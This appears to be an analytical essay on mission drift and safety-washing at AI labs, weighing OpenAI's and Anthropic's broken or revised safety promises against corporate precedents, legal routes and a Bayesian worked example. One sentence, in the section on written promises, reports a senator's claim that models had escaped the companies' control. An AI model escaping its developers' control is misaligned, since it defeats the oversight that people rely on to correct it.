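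*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) found that the average loan from 379 lenders in 74 countries did not grow between 1998 and 2008, although average income in developing countries almost doubled. This is evidence against the popular belief that microfinance lenders in general had drifted, but lenders with smaller loans may have joined the sample later, which would hide some drift. Lenders with higher profits or higher costs per client tended to make larger loans, and costs mattered more than profits. An organisation whose work is extremely expensive, such as a frontier AI lab, can therefore come under pressure to drift even if nobody there is greedy.

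AI labs publish no figure as convenient as loan size. The nearest equivalent may be the share of computing power that goes to safety research, but that share can fall while the amount of computing power for safety rises if the company grows fast enough.

### Planned and unplanned change

Grimes and colleagues include planned changes in their definition of drift. They predicted that outsiders would find a coordinated change less inauthentic than a series of scattered ones, because it looks like a deliberate extension of the mission. Google, for example, moved into robotics and biotechnology without much damage to its image, whereas General Motors confused customers when the managers of its car brands acted independently.

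In a reply, *Anchors Aweigh? Then Time to Head Upstream*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) objected that this doesn't distinguish drift from ordinary strategic change. Earlier researchers had thought of drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect. The reply also made the opposite prediction about blame, that people would punish intentional departures more harshly because they are easier to see and harder to excuse.

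Neither paper tested its prediction, but reactions to Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) give both predictions some support. Williams, Freund and Mowshowitz all preferred an open change to a quiet breach, but Mowshowitz still blamed Anthropic for breaking the promise. An open announcement can earn a company credit for honesty while also drawing attention to the broken promise.

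Drift is also harder to recognise in some organisations than in others. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) distinguished differentiated from integrated organisations. A differentiated organisation has one activity for profit and another for its mission, as Wolf and Mair (2019) explain, while an integrated one pursues both through a single activity. A museum with a gift shop is differentiated, and visitors would notice if the shop took over the galleries. Anthropic is closer to integrated, because it sells the same models its safety researchers study.

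Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argued that outsiders have no clear standard for judging drift in an integrated organisation. They may see a stronger model as progress towards safety or as a departure from it, depending on whether they accept the company's account of how the two are connected. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, accused lenders of drift when they became profit-making companies. According to the reply, this criticism faded after others argued that lenders needed investors' money to reach enough poor people. Anthropic makes much the same argument for building frontier models, but the fading of the criticism in microfinance doesn't show that the argument is correct.

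Ebrahim and colleagues thought boards were important in preventing drift. A company that has set up a body to watch over its mission can less easily claim that nobody noticed a change. OpenAI now has a safety committee and Anthropic a trust, so drift should be a less believable excuse for either company than it was in 2023. But Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2023), in *An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance*, found that boards also need ways to help members from different backgrounds understand one another and to keep talking with senior managers.

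### Gaps between words and deeds

Researchers use "decoupling" to mean a gap between an organisation's formal commitments and what it does or achieves. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, described two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as when a lab skips a test it promised to run. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose, as when a lab runs every promised test but none of them could detect the danger.

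Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was the more common and more consequential form. They expected it to make organisations more complicated, keep them in constant reform and divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic published nine versions of its RSP in less than three years, which looks like constant reform, though a company learning about a new technology would also revise its rules often. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research into what CSR activities achieve, as well as whether companies carry them out. Studying what policies achieve is especially hard in AI safety, because a policy against rare catastrophes can look successful for years before it fails.

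The best evidence on washing and drift comes from *Faking It or Muddling Through?* by Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012). They studied 17 multinational companies and interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union officials. They grouped the companies by industry and size, and each group included at least one that carried out its CSR policies and one that largely did not.

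Some of the companies that fell short were deliberately deceiving outsiders. This happened where outsiders knew much less than managers did, and it depended on what managers thought was in the company's interest. Others fell short without anyone intending to deceive, because outsiders wanted incompatible things from them, managers disagreed about how to respond, and different parts of the company acted inconsistently.

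AI labs face both conditions. They know far more about their models than outsiders do, and outsiders disagree about what a safe lab would look like. We therefore cannot tell from a lab's circumstances which explanation is right. But the study suggests looking at whether the lab's managers agreed, since muddling through is more likely when managers disagree.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a company may improve by announcing goals it does not yet meet. CSR managers in Britain, Ireland and the United States made a similar point in interviews with Lisa Koep. One executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing. Anthropic also said its original RSP had pushed staff to build better safeguards.

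This effect may not last. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that ambitious statements at first attract scrutiny from a company's staff, but that staff disengage if managers keep repeating statements that contradict what the company does. The defence also works better for goals than for promises, because a company that says it hopes to halve its emissions is telling people it might fail, whereas a promise to pause invites them to rely on it.

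### What to look for

The table lists what we would expect to find if each explanation were the main reason a promise was broken or abandoned. It covers only the plainest form of washing, in which managers never seriously meant to keep the promise.

| Evidence | Washing | Drift | Compromise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company ignores the promise as soon as it costs anything | Many small changes with no clear date | One decision, made when competitors or funders raise the cost | A change after new evidence about safety, whatever the cost |
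| Disclosure | None, or a vague statement after exposure | None until somebody notices | An announcement of what the company is giving up and why | Open argument about the evidence |
| Internal debate | Mostly about reputation | Little sign that anyone made a decision | About what to give up and what that would protect | About which measures make a model safe |
| Later advertising | Unchanged or stronger | Unchanged from habit | Revised to match the new policy | Unchanged if managers think the product is as safe as before |
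| Willingness to pay a cost | Only for publicity | Declines gradually | Still high for the part of the mission that remains | High for the measures managers believe in |

Timing separates these explanations less well than critics often assume. A company that drops a promise just as it becomes hard to keep may have been insincere or may be compromising, since it has no need to compromise while the promise is easy to keep. The timing is better evidence against disagreement, because new evidence about safety could arrive just as easily before the promise became hard to keep.

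Records of internal debate would help most, but outsiders rarely see them unless a lawsuit brings them out, as happened with Philip Morris.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

OpenAI never announced that it was cutting back its pledge to the superalignment team, and the public learned from journalists that the team's requests had been refused. This silence does little to support compromise as the explanation, because directors who had knowingly traded the pledge for something else could have explained why.

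*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that OpenAI could have given about 20% of its computing power to safety for most of its history, but that growing investment and competition made this impossible. This explains the pressure on OpenAI better than it explains the broken pledge. The pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, so growth should have made it easier to keep, unless demand for the company's products was growing even faster than its supply of chips.

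OpenAI could attribute its conduct to disagreement, since its leaders may have thought that safety researchers did more good in other teams. Its later statement that the 20% covered safety work across the company fits that explanation, but it also fits what Grimes and colleagues call abstracting, in which an organisation broadens its description of itself until it covers both the old claim and the new conduct.

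Drift and safety-washing remain the most likely explanations, and OpenAI's 2023 computing budget might help tell them apart. If planners set aside the promised computing power that year and product teams gradually took it, the company drifted from its pledge. If nobody ever planned for it, OpenAI probably made the announcement mainly for its effect on the public and recruits.

### The promise to help a careful rival

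It is less certain that OpenAI has broken its promise to assist a careful rival. Altman's 2026 principles omit the promise, but it is still in the Charter. No rival is known to have met the conditions, so keeping the promise has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up.

OpenAI did not explain the omission, which came when Altman's own prediction about AGI implied that the promise might soon matter. Both facts are evidence for washing or drift and against compromise. But Altman may simply have written about what concerned him that year, without checking his text against an eight-year-old document.

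Disagreement is more plausible here than it first appears. Altman's principles warn against a few companies controlling powerful AI, and a leading lab that absorbed its closest competitor's staff and computing power would concentrate control further. Someone could sincerely conclude that the promise had become dangerous. But Altman did not make this argument, and a company that had changed its mind for such a good reason would probably have given it.

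OpenAI could settle much of this by saying whether the promise still applies. A clear "no" with reasons would point towards compromise or disagreement.

### The change to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the RSP is best described as compromise. The company explained the change openly, kept some of its safeguards regardless of what competitors did, and had debated something similar internally for at least a year. Its refusal of the military's terms that same month suggests that its leaders would still make sacrifices for some of their principles.

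Other evidence fits less well. Anthropic repeated its public commitment in March 2025, during that debate, and Daniela Amodei was still advertising a "safety-first" culture nine months after the rewrite.

The change can also be read as disagreement, because Anthropic said it had learned that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. That is a reason to redesign the tests, but it does not explain the most important part of the change, which was making the duty to delay depend on competitors.

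### A worked update

One could combine these considerations using Bayes' rule, a standard method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. One starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and divides each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose someone judging the RSP change starts by giving each of the four explanations a 25% probability. The table shows invented figures for how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

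| Explanation | Open announcement with reasons | Change when the promise became costly | Probability after both | Unchanged safety advertising | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 16% | 0.9 | 29% |
| Drift | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19% | 0.7 | 26% |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Disagreement | 0.6 | 0.3 | 16% | 0.5 | 16% |

For washing, the first two figures multiply to 0.18. The products for drift, compromise and disagreement are 0.21, 0.56 and 0.18, which brings the total to 1.13. Dividing 0.18 by 1.13 gives 16%. Multiplying the four products by the advertising figures gives 0.162, 0.147, 0.168 and 0.090, and dividing each of these by their total of 0.567 gives the final column. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

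After the first two pieces of evidence, compromise looks more than twice as likely as any other explanation. The unchanged advertising then removes nearly all of compromise's lead over washing, because on these figures a company that had knowingly given up part of its mission would leave its advertising unchanged only three times in ten.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The four explanations start out equally likely. Someone who already distrusts Anthropic would start higher on washing.
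- Exactly one explanation is right. In practice, a company can make a real compromise and also mislead people about it.
- The pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is fixed. They may not be, because a company that has explained itself openly might feel freer to leave its advertising alone.
- The figures are reasonable. They are guesses, since nobody has a record of similar cases from which to estimate them.

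The result depends heavily on these guesses. Anthropic's policy was public and critics compared each version with the last, so even an insincere company might have announced the change because it expected critics to notice it anyway. If the chance that a safety-washing company would announce the change openly is 0.5 rather than 0.2, the final probability of safety-washing rises from 29% to 50%.

One could equally argue that 0.3 is too low for the probability of unchanged advertising under compromise. Directors who had weakened one promise might still believe that their lab was the safest, and say so. Doubling the figure to 0.6 raises compromise to 46% and lowers washing to 22%. People who agree on all the facts about the RSP can therefore reach quite different conclusions about Anthropic, but the calculation at least shows which judgement they disagree on.

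### When a company knows and keeps the old branding

Managers may not notice drift at first. Once they do, they can correct the conduct, correct the claims or leave both alone. If they leave both alone, they are choosing to let the public keep believing something they know is wrong, and it seems reasonable to call that washing.

Ben & Jerry's kept its "all natural" label for eight years after the first complaint. Managers may have thought the complaint was mistaken, but they could no longer say that nobody had raised the problem.

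Critics can be too quick to call something safety-washing. Knowledge is often scattered in a large company. A researcher may know that testing has become shorter while the people who write the advertisements do not, so it is unclear when the company as a whole knows. Managers also need time to decide whether to change the conduct or the claim. If critics call every delay safety-washing, managers may prefer not to investigate.

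Supporters of aspirational talk could add that keeping the old branding may help restore the earlier conduct. Employees can point to a slogan about safety when they ask for more testing, but they can no longer do so if managers rewrite the slogan to match what the company now does. This argument defends a slogan only if the public understands it as a goal. A company could keep the goal and say that it is not yet meeting it.

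Drift therefore becomes washing when someone who can correct a claim knows it is misleading and has had a fair chance to correct it. For an AI lab, that chance comes at the latest when it next updates the web page or makes the claim to investors. On the broad definition of safety-washing, the public may have had too good an impression of the company even before then, but managers deserve more blame once they know.

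### Whether intent matters to the people misled

People who relied on a lab's apparent commitment to safety lose as much if the lab drifted as if it lied. They include a researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of a lab's promise and a legislator who voted against a safety law because the companies already seemed careful. American consumer law does not require proof of intent. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) sets aside a speaker's sincerity because outsiders can hardly establish it and a statement can succeed or fail without it.

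But people who have been misled also have to decide what to do next, and for that they need to know whether the company meant to mislead them. A company that made an honest mistake will probably correct it once someone points it out, and may keep its other promises, whereas a lie gives people a reason to doubt everything the company says. Jordan's experiments on hypocrisy suggest that many people would also consider a deliberate lie a further wrong.

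Intent therefore matters little to how much someone has already lost, but a good deal to whether they should trust the company again. Outsiders can judge whether to trust it by watching what it does after someone shows it the gap between its claims and its conduct. The Body Shop, for example, changed its slogan about animal testing after a court ruling, but refused to give figures for its fair trade purchases.

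### Whether mission-founded labs do better

If founders' missions affect how companies behave, mission-founded labs should perform better than others on safety. One comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table also includes overall scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

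| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | F | F |
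| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second, with an average score of 2.47, compared with 0.93 for the other seven companies. But two companies are a small sample, and the result depends on which companies count as mission-founded. Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years before starting xAI. If xAI counts as well, the average for mission-founded labs falls to 1.86.

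Google DeepMind belongs to a company that made its money from advertising, yet it scored only 0.27 points less than OpenAI. OpenAI scored 0.38 points less than Anthropic. A company therefore doesn't need a founding mission to score fairly high, and OpenAI's mission has not kept its score level with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind has also gained on Anthropic since 2025, though the institute changed some of its indicators, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

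Existential safety, which concerns whether a company could keep control of extremely capable AI, is the category closest to the reason Anthropic's founders gave for starting the company. Anthropic and OpenAI consider this their most important task, and the reviewers gave them both the highest grade for it, but that grade was only a D+.

The index may also reward companies for publishing documents. Reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey that five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The four that did not respond, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, took the last four places. They may be less safe, but a company that behaves well and says little would also score badly. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety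 controls.

This weakness matters especially for mission-founded labs, because a company that recruits and sells on its reputation for safety has more reason to publish safety policies. A high grade for its documents cannot rule out either kind of decoupling. The institute warned that public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to what their companies do. It did not include Anthropic in that warning.

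The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and Axios noted that several of the reviewers are seriously worried about advanced AI. These views could make all the grades harsh, but they do not obviously favour Anthropic. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement that called Anthropic unsafe.

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for changing the RSP, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that it reverse the change. But the reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI were founded to make AI safe and Meta was not, yet all three retreated from the same kind of promise. Competition explains this better than anything particular to Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes it less likely that either lab planned from the start to break its promise. The shared retreat also suggests that a founding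 mission did little to protect this promise once competitors were close.

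## Whether founders' sincerity makes exposure harder or easier

A founding mission may do little to protect a lab's promises, but it could still affect how soon outsiders notice that the lab has weakened them. To expose a gap between a company's claims and its conduct, critics have to find it and then convince people it exists, though even then the company may carry on as before. A founder's sincerity can help critics with one of these steps and hinder them with the other.

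### Six companies compared

The table gives each company's first prominent claim to responsibility or a moral purpose, and the first major charge that its conduct fell short.

| Company | First public claim | First major charge | Years between | Who made it | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 1999, campaign about its gifts | By 2001, advertising the gifts cost more than the gifts | About 2 | Journalists and a congressman | Published spending figures | Little visible |
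| BP | 1997, Browne's speech | 1997, greenwash | 0 | Campaign groups | What BP openly sold | None visible |
| The Body Shop | 1980, mission statement | 1989, misleading slogan on animal testing | 9 | A German court | Normal practice in the cosmetics industry | New slogan |
| Ben & Jerry's | 1985, share of profits for charity | 2002, inaccurate "all natural" label | 17 | A consumer group | Lists of ingredients | Label removed after 2010 complaint |
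| OpenAI | 2015, founding announcement | 2024, betrayal of its nonprofit purpose | 8 | Elon Musk, co-founder and competitor | Founding documents, then private papers | Case dismissed as too late |
| Anthropic | 2021, founded for safety | 2024, pushing the frontier after implying it would not | 3 | People in AI safety | Memories of conversations, and test scores | None visible |

The two companies that took up responsibility under pressure faced a charge within about two years, while the four with founding missions went about nine years on average before facing one. We would expect this if people trust sincere founders and check them less, but six cases are very few and the dates depend on judgement. For example, people had criticised OpenAI since at least 2019, when it added a for-profit arm, and using that date would cut its figure from eight years to about three.

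A company also has to fall short of its promises before anyone can expose it. OpenAI had no for-profit arm in its first three years, so for part of that time there was less to expose. However, all six companies are in the table because somebody accused them, so the table would leave out a company whose trusted founder broke promises without anyone noticing.

### Fame, social media and a suspicious public

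Critics have found recent gaps at AI labs much faster. Within about a year of OpenAI's computing pledge, journalists reported that its superalignment team had not received the promised computing power. Critics compared Anthropic's new scaling policy with the old one as soon as it came out. But Entine's charge about the origins of The Body Shop concerned events 18 years earlier. Anita Roddick seems to have believed in her causes as strongly as the labs' founders believed in theirs, so sincerity cannot explain this difference.

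Fame and social media explain more of it. Entine published in a small magazine after Vanity Fair turned him down, whereas Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The public was also ready to listen. Fortune (2026) reported that three polling and research organisations had found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Those worries are not about broken promises, but people who already resent an industry are easier to convince that it has misled them.

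If fame matters more than a founding mission, critics should be just as quick to accuse well-known AI companies that were founded without a safety mission. An August 2026 letter from Senator Bernie Sanders to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggests that they are. Sanders (2026) accused all three of "a betrayal of your own stated commitments" and told them to pause. He quoted a promise Meta made in 2025 to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. Meta was not founded to make AI safe, but its written promise was as useful to Sanders as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

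### Finding the gap

Trust can stop people from asking for anything in writing. Dustin Moskovitz reportedly concluded from only a conversation with Dario Amodei that Anthropic would hold back from the frontier. A less trusting investor might have asked for a contract, which critics could then have checked.

Sincere founders may also leave no hidden admission to find, because their private papers will mostly match what they tell the public. Philip Morris's managers, by contrast, wrote in 1991 that they would judge their youth programmes partly by their effect on legislation. Greg Brockman's 2017 journal is the best-known private admission from an AI lab, and it reads more like a founder worrying about honesty than one planning a deception. Critics of a lab may therefore do better to look for budgets and test schedules than for a confession.

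Vague promises are hard to break, because a company can reinterpret them to fit what it has done. But founders who intend to keep a promise have less reason to make it vague. Anthropic's stated public benefit would fit almost any product launch, but in its 2023 scaling policy the company stated in bold type when it would pause. Sanders quoted that sentence almost three years later. He did not mention that Anthropic had replaced the policy in February 2026, so critics can still use a written promise after a company withdraws it.

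Sanders still had to argue that the time to pause had come. He pointed out that models had escaped the companies' control and that AI had created new viruses. A lab could reply that neither event crossed the threshold in its policy. Written promises make it easier to see what a company said it would do, but people may still disagree about whether the conditions for doing it have been met.

Changes to a written policy are easier to spot. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of its numerical limits with more qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, an independent group that grades how AI developers manage risk, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's policy and its value, SaferAI cut the score again to 1.7 in October 2025.

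Mission-founded companies also hire people who care enough to object publicly, as Coxon did. Much of the best evidence about The Body Shop came from Roddick's former business partner and publicists, and Ben & Jerry's founders have become its new owner's most effective critics. Researchers studying Philip Morris had to wait until lawsuits forced the company to release its documents. This is a difference of degree, since the tobacco industry had whistleblowers too, most famously Jeffrey Wigand of Brown & Williamson.

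### Critics who share friends and funders with the labs

The people best able to judge an AI lab often depend on it, or on people close to it. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in Anthropic's first round. His grant programme, which supports many safety groups, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024.

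Anthropic's founders could soon be far larger donors. At a market value of $1 trillion, their pledges to give away 80% of their stakes would be worth nearly $80 billion. Hoping for a grant may be enough to make a safety group careful about what it publishes, even if it never receives any of this money. Researchers may also want jobs at the labs, and a lab could withdraw the model access that evaluators need.

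Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, has said that some groups supported it privately but were afraid to sign. If he is right, more experts agree with the statement than signed it, and some of those who did not sign may know Anthropic well.

Outsiders cannot check this unless the groups come forward. Hendrycks wanted signatures, and people who turn down a campaigner may find it easier to say they are afraid than that they disagree. A group could also accept that Anthropic is racing but not that its regulatory proposals are self-serving. Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, which is another reason to want confirmation from somebody else.

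These ties do not seem to silence everyone. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and still organised the statement. Some of the earliest and most detailed criticism of Anthropic came from the same community as its early staff and donors. Much of it came from individuals writing on forums and blogs, who have less to lose than an organisation with salaries to pay. Dependence on the labs may therefore do more to keep organisations quiet than to keep information from becoming public.

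Friendship with founders can make critics better informed. When Daniela Amodei told Wired that effective altruism was "a bit of an outdated term", members of the movement quickly listed its many links to her company, including her husband's career and the early donors. A reporter who had never met any of these people would probably have taken much longer to compile the list.

### Getting people to believe it

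Some research on corporate motives suggests that goodwill can make people slower to think badly of a company. Anthropic has gained some of that goodwill by accepting costs. Semafor reported that most of its fights with the White House had strengthened its "safety-first reputation" among the engineers it wants to recruit. Someone who watched the company risk its military business over autonomous weapons may find it hard to believe that its other principles are only marketing.

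The labs' own warnings make a critic's work easier, because journalists need no leak to show the tension between calling for a slowdown and speeding up. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* set those warnings beside the companies' new models and plans to sell shares. In one of the warnings, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause". Anthropic disclosed in the same paper that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's software as of May 2026.

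Senior staff can also make an accusation more believable by agreeing with it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies to Coxon's resignation more shocking than the resignation itself, especially Evan Hubinger's statement that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

But a company that has always said its technology is dangerous can treat such criticism as old news. After Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said the company had always been open about both the benefits of AI and its "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That answers the accusation that Anthropic is hiding the danger, but not the accusation that it is weakening a promise, because people can't learn from a general warning about AI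 which safeguards the company has dropped.

People who see the same contradiction may want opposite things done about it. The Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained in October 2026 that Anthropic was inviting Americans to share in its growth while warning that its technology might wipe them out. According to 李's Chinese-language article *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, he urged Dario Amodei to talk more about AI's benefits. Moreno wanted Amodei to change what he said, whereas Sanders had asked him to change the company's conduct. Following Moreno's advice would bring Anthropic's words closer to its conduct without making anyone safer.

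### Making it matter

Anthropic's critics have been much more successful at getting attention than at hurting its business. SaferAI's low rating of Anthropic stayed public while the company's value rose by more than $900 billion. The day after *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared, Anthropic completed the biggest share offering ever, despite what AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) described as public anxiety about threats to lives and livelihoods. Investors could already have read the statement when they pushed the price up on the first day, though the shares later fell.

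Some investors may not have believed the critics, while others may have believed them and bought anyway, since a lab that won't pause alone is likely to earn more than one that will. Shareholders are therefore unlikely to enforce a promise that would cost them money, unless they care about the danger or expect an accident to ruin the company.

Some investors cannot easily sell either. In May 2026 ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when the company went public. They were worried about overlaps between Sam Altman's personal investments and companies that did business with OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported that they argued state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers", because the pooled funds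 they invest in would include the shares.

### Consumer protection law and the FTC inquiry

Under consumer protection law, the FTC does not have to prove what anyone at a lab was thinking, which is the hardest part of the argument about founders.

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that news of the inquiry came out on 30 September, while the companies were facing questions about previously undisclosed security incidents. On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. The agency asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

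The FTC also asked for marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew, much as researchers did with Philip Morris. The public may not see the results, though, because the FTC generally keeps such documents confidential unless it brings a case.

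Under the FTC's test, a misleading claim has to affect consumers' decisions. Someone who pays for Claude to write software may never have heard of the scaling policy, though a bank choosing a supplier might care more about it. Courts tend to treat a company's vague praise of its own product as harmless boasting, so "safety-first" would be harder to challenge than a statement that the company had run a particular test. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

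A case about ordinary harm to users may be easier to win than one about catastrophic risk. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. Lawyers in that case can look for people who have already been hurt, but nobody can show how many people a weakened policy on catastrophic risk will harm.

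Politics makes the inquiry harder to interpret. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs President Trump's task force on superintelligence, and Anthropic has been in repeated disputes with the administration. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny and that the inquiry could force it to change its models. The investigation alone does not establish that anyone broke the law. If the FTC does accuse Anthropic of deception, many people will want to know whether it gave the same treatment to companies the White House liked better.

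### Securities law after a listing

The State of AI, a newsletter, argued that talking about extinction had unusually few consequences for Anthropic while it was a private company. Once it decided to sell shares to the public, its officers and directors had to sign a description of the risks and file it with the SEC. Anthropic's description, including its warning of existential risks, ran to more than 90 pages, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

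Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But frank warnings protect a company, because investors who were told that AI might kill everyone would struggle to claim that the company hid the risk.

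Sincerity also protects a company when it states an opinion. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honestly held opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A director who wrote that Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, and believed it, would face legal risk mainly if the filing omitted tests that suggested otherwise. Under a different rule, investors suing for securities fraud must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

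Investors suing under Section 11 must also trace their shares to the registration statement, which becomes harder once shares from other sources are on the market. The Comptroller of Maryland (2026) and other public officials and pension managers raised this concern about SpaceX's listing, because early insider sales could shorten the time in which investors can trace their shares. Anthropic let employees sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, so some of its investors could face the same problem.

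The listing made Anthropic's public benefit easier to enforce, because shareholders now need only $2 million in shares to sue over it. Before, they needed 2% of the company, a stake worth $7.6 billion at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Many pension funds could afford the new minimum, though the law still gives directors wide discretion.

### State officials and attorneys general

Several public officials sought concessions from Anthropic before its IPO. In mid-October Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, wrote to Dario Amodei asking the company to delay. Amodei had himself called for the industry to slow down, as AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) noted. Levine wanted Anthropic to address concerns about its governance, safety and pace of work first, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges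 Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic did not delay. According to a post on X repeated in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), it did begin talking to Levine within days.

In a letter on 27 October, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' abilities, how selling shares would affect the risks, and how much of its growth came from customers with no financial ties to it. The Chinese-language report *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) found no public sign that her letter had changed the timetable.

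Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico made more specific demands just before trading began. 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026), also in Chinese, lists three:

- explain how the company will manage the existential risks it has warned about
- give shareholders real power, with an end date for the founders' special rights and more information about the Long-Term Benefit Trust
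- report publicly on what delaying a model would do to revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profits.

The demand for a report on delays would be the most useful to critics, because the report would let outsiders check whether Anthropic can still afford a pause. Weakening the founders' control is less clearly good for safety, because it would give more power to shareholders, many of whom would lose money from a pause.

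These officials could ask Anthropic for information but could not compel it to answer. They wrote mainly on behalf of pension funds that might buy the shares, and Anthropic had plenty of other buyers. The officials from all five states were Democrats, so a company trying to stay on good terms with a Republican administration may also have had political reasons to disclose little.

Attorneys general have much more power over a charity. In 2025, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware used it to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control of the company and to make safety decisions depend on the mission alone. They got these terms without proving that anyone had lied or facing the three-year deadline that ended Musk's lawsuit. No other critic in these six cases has changed an AI lab's structure so much.

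Bonta and Jennings could do this only because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders chose a public benefit corporation, which has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. If OpenAI's founders had cared less about the public in 2015, they might have started an ordinary company, and the two attorneys general would have had far less to bargain with.
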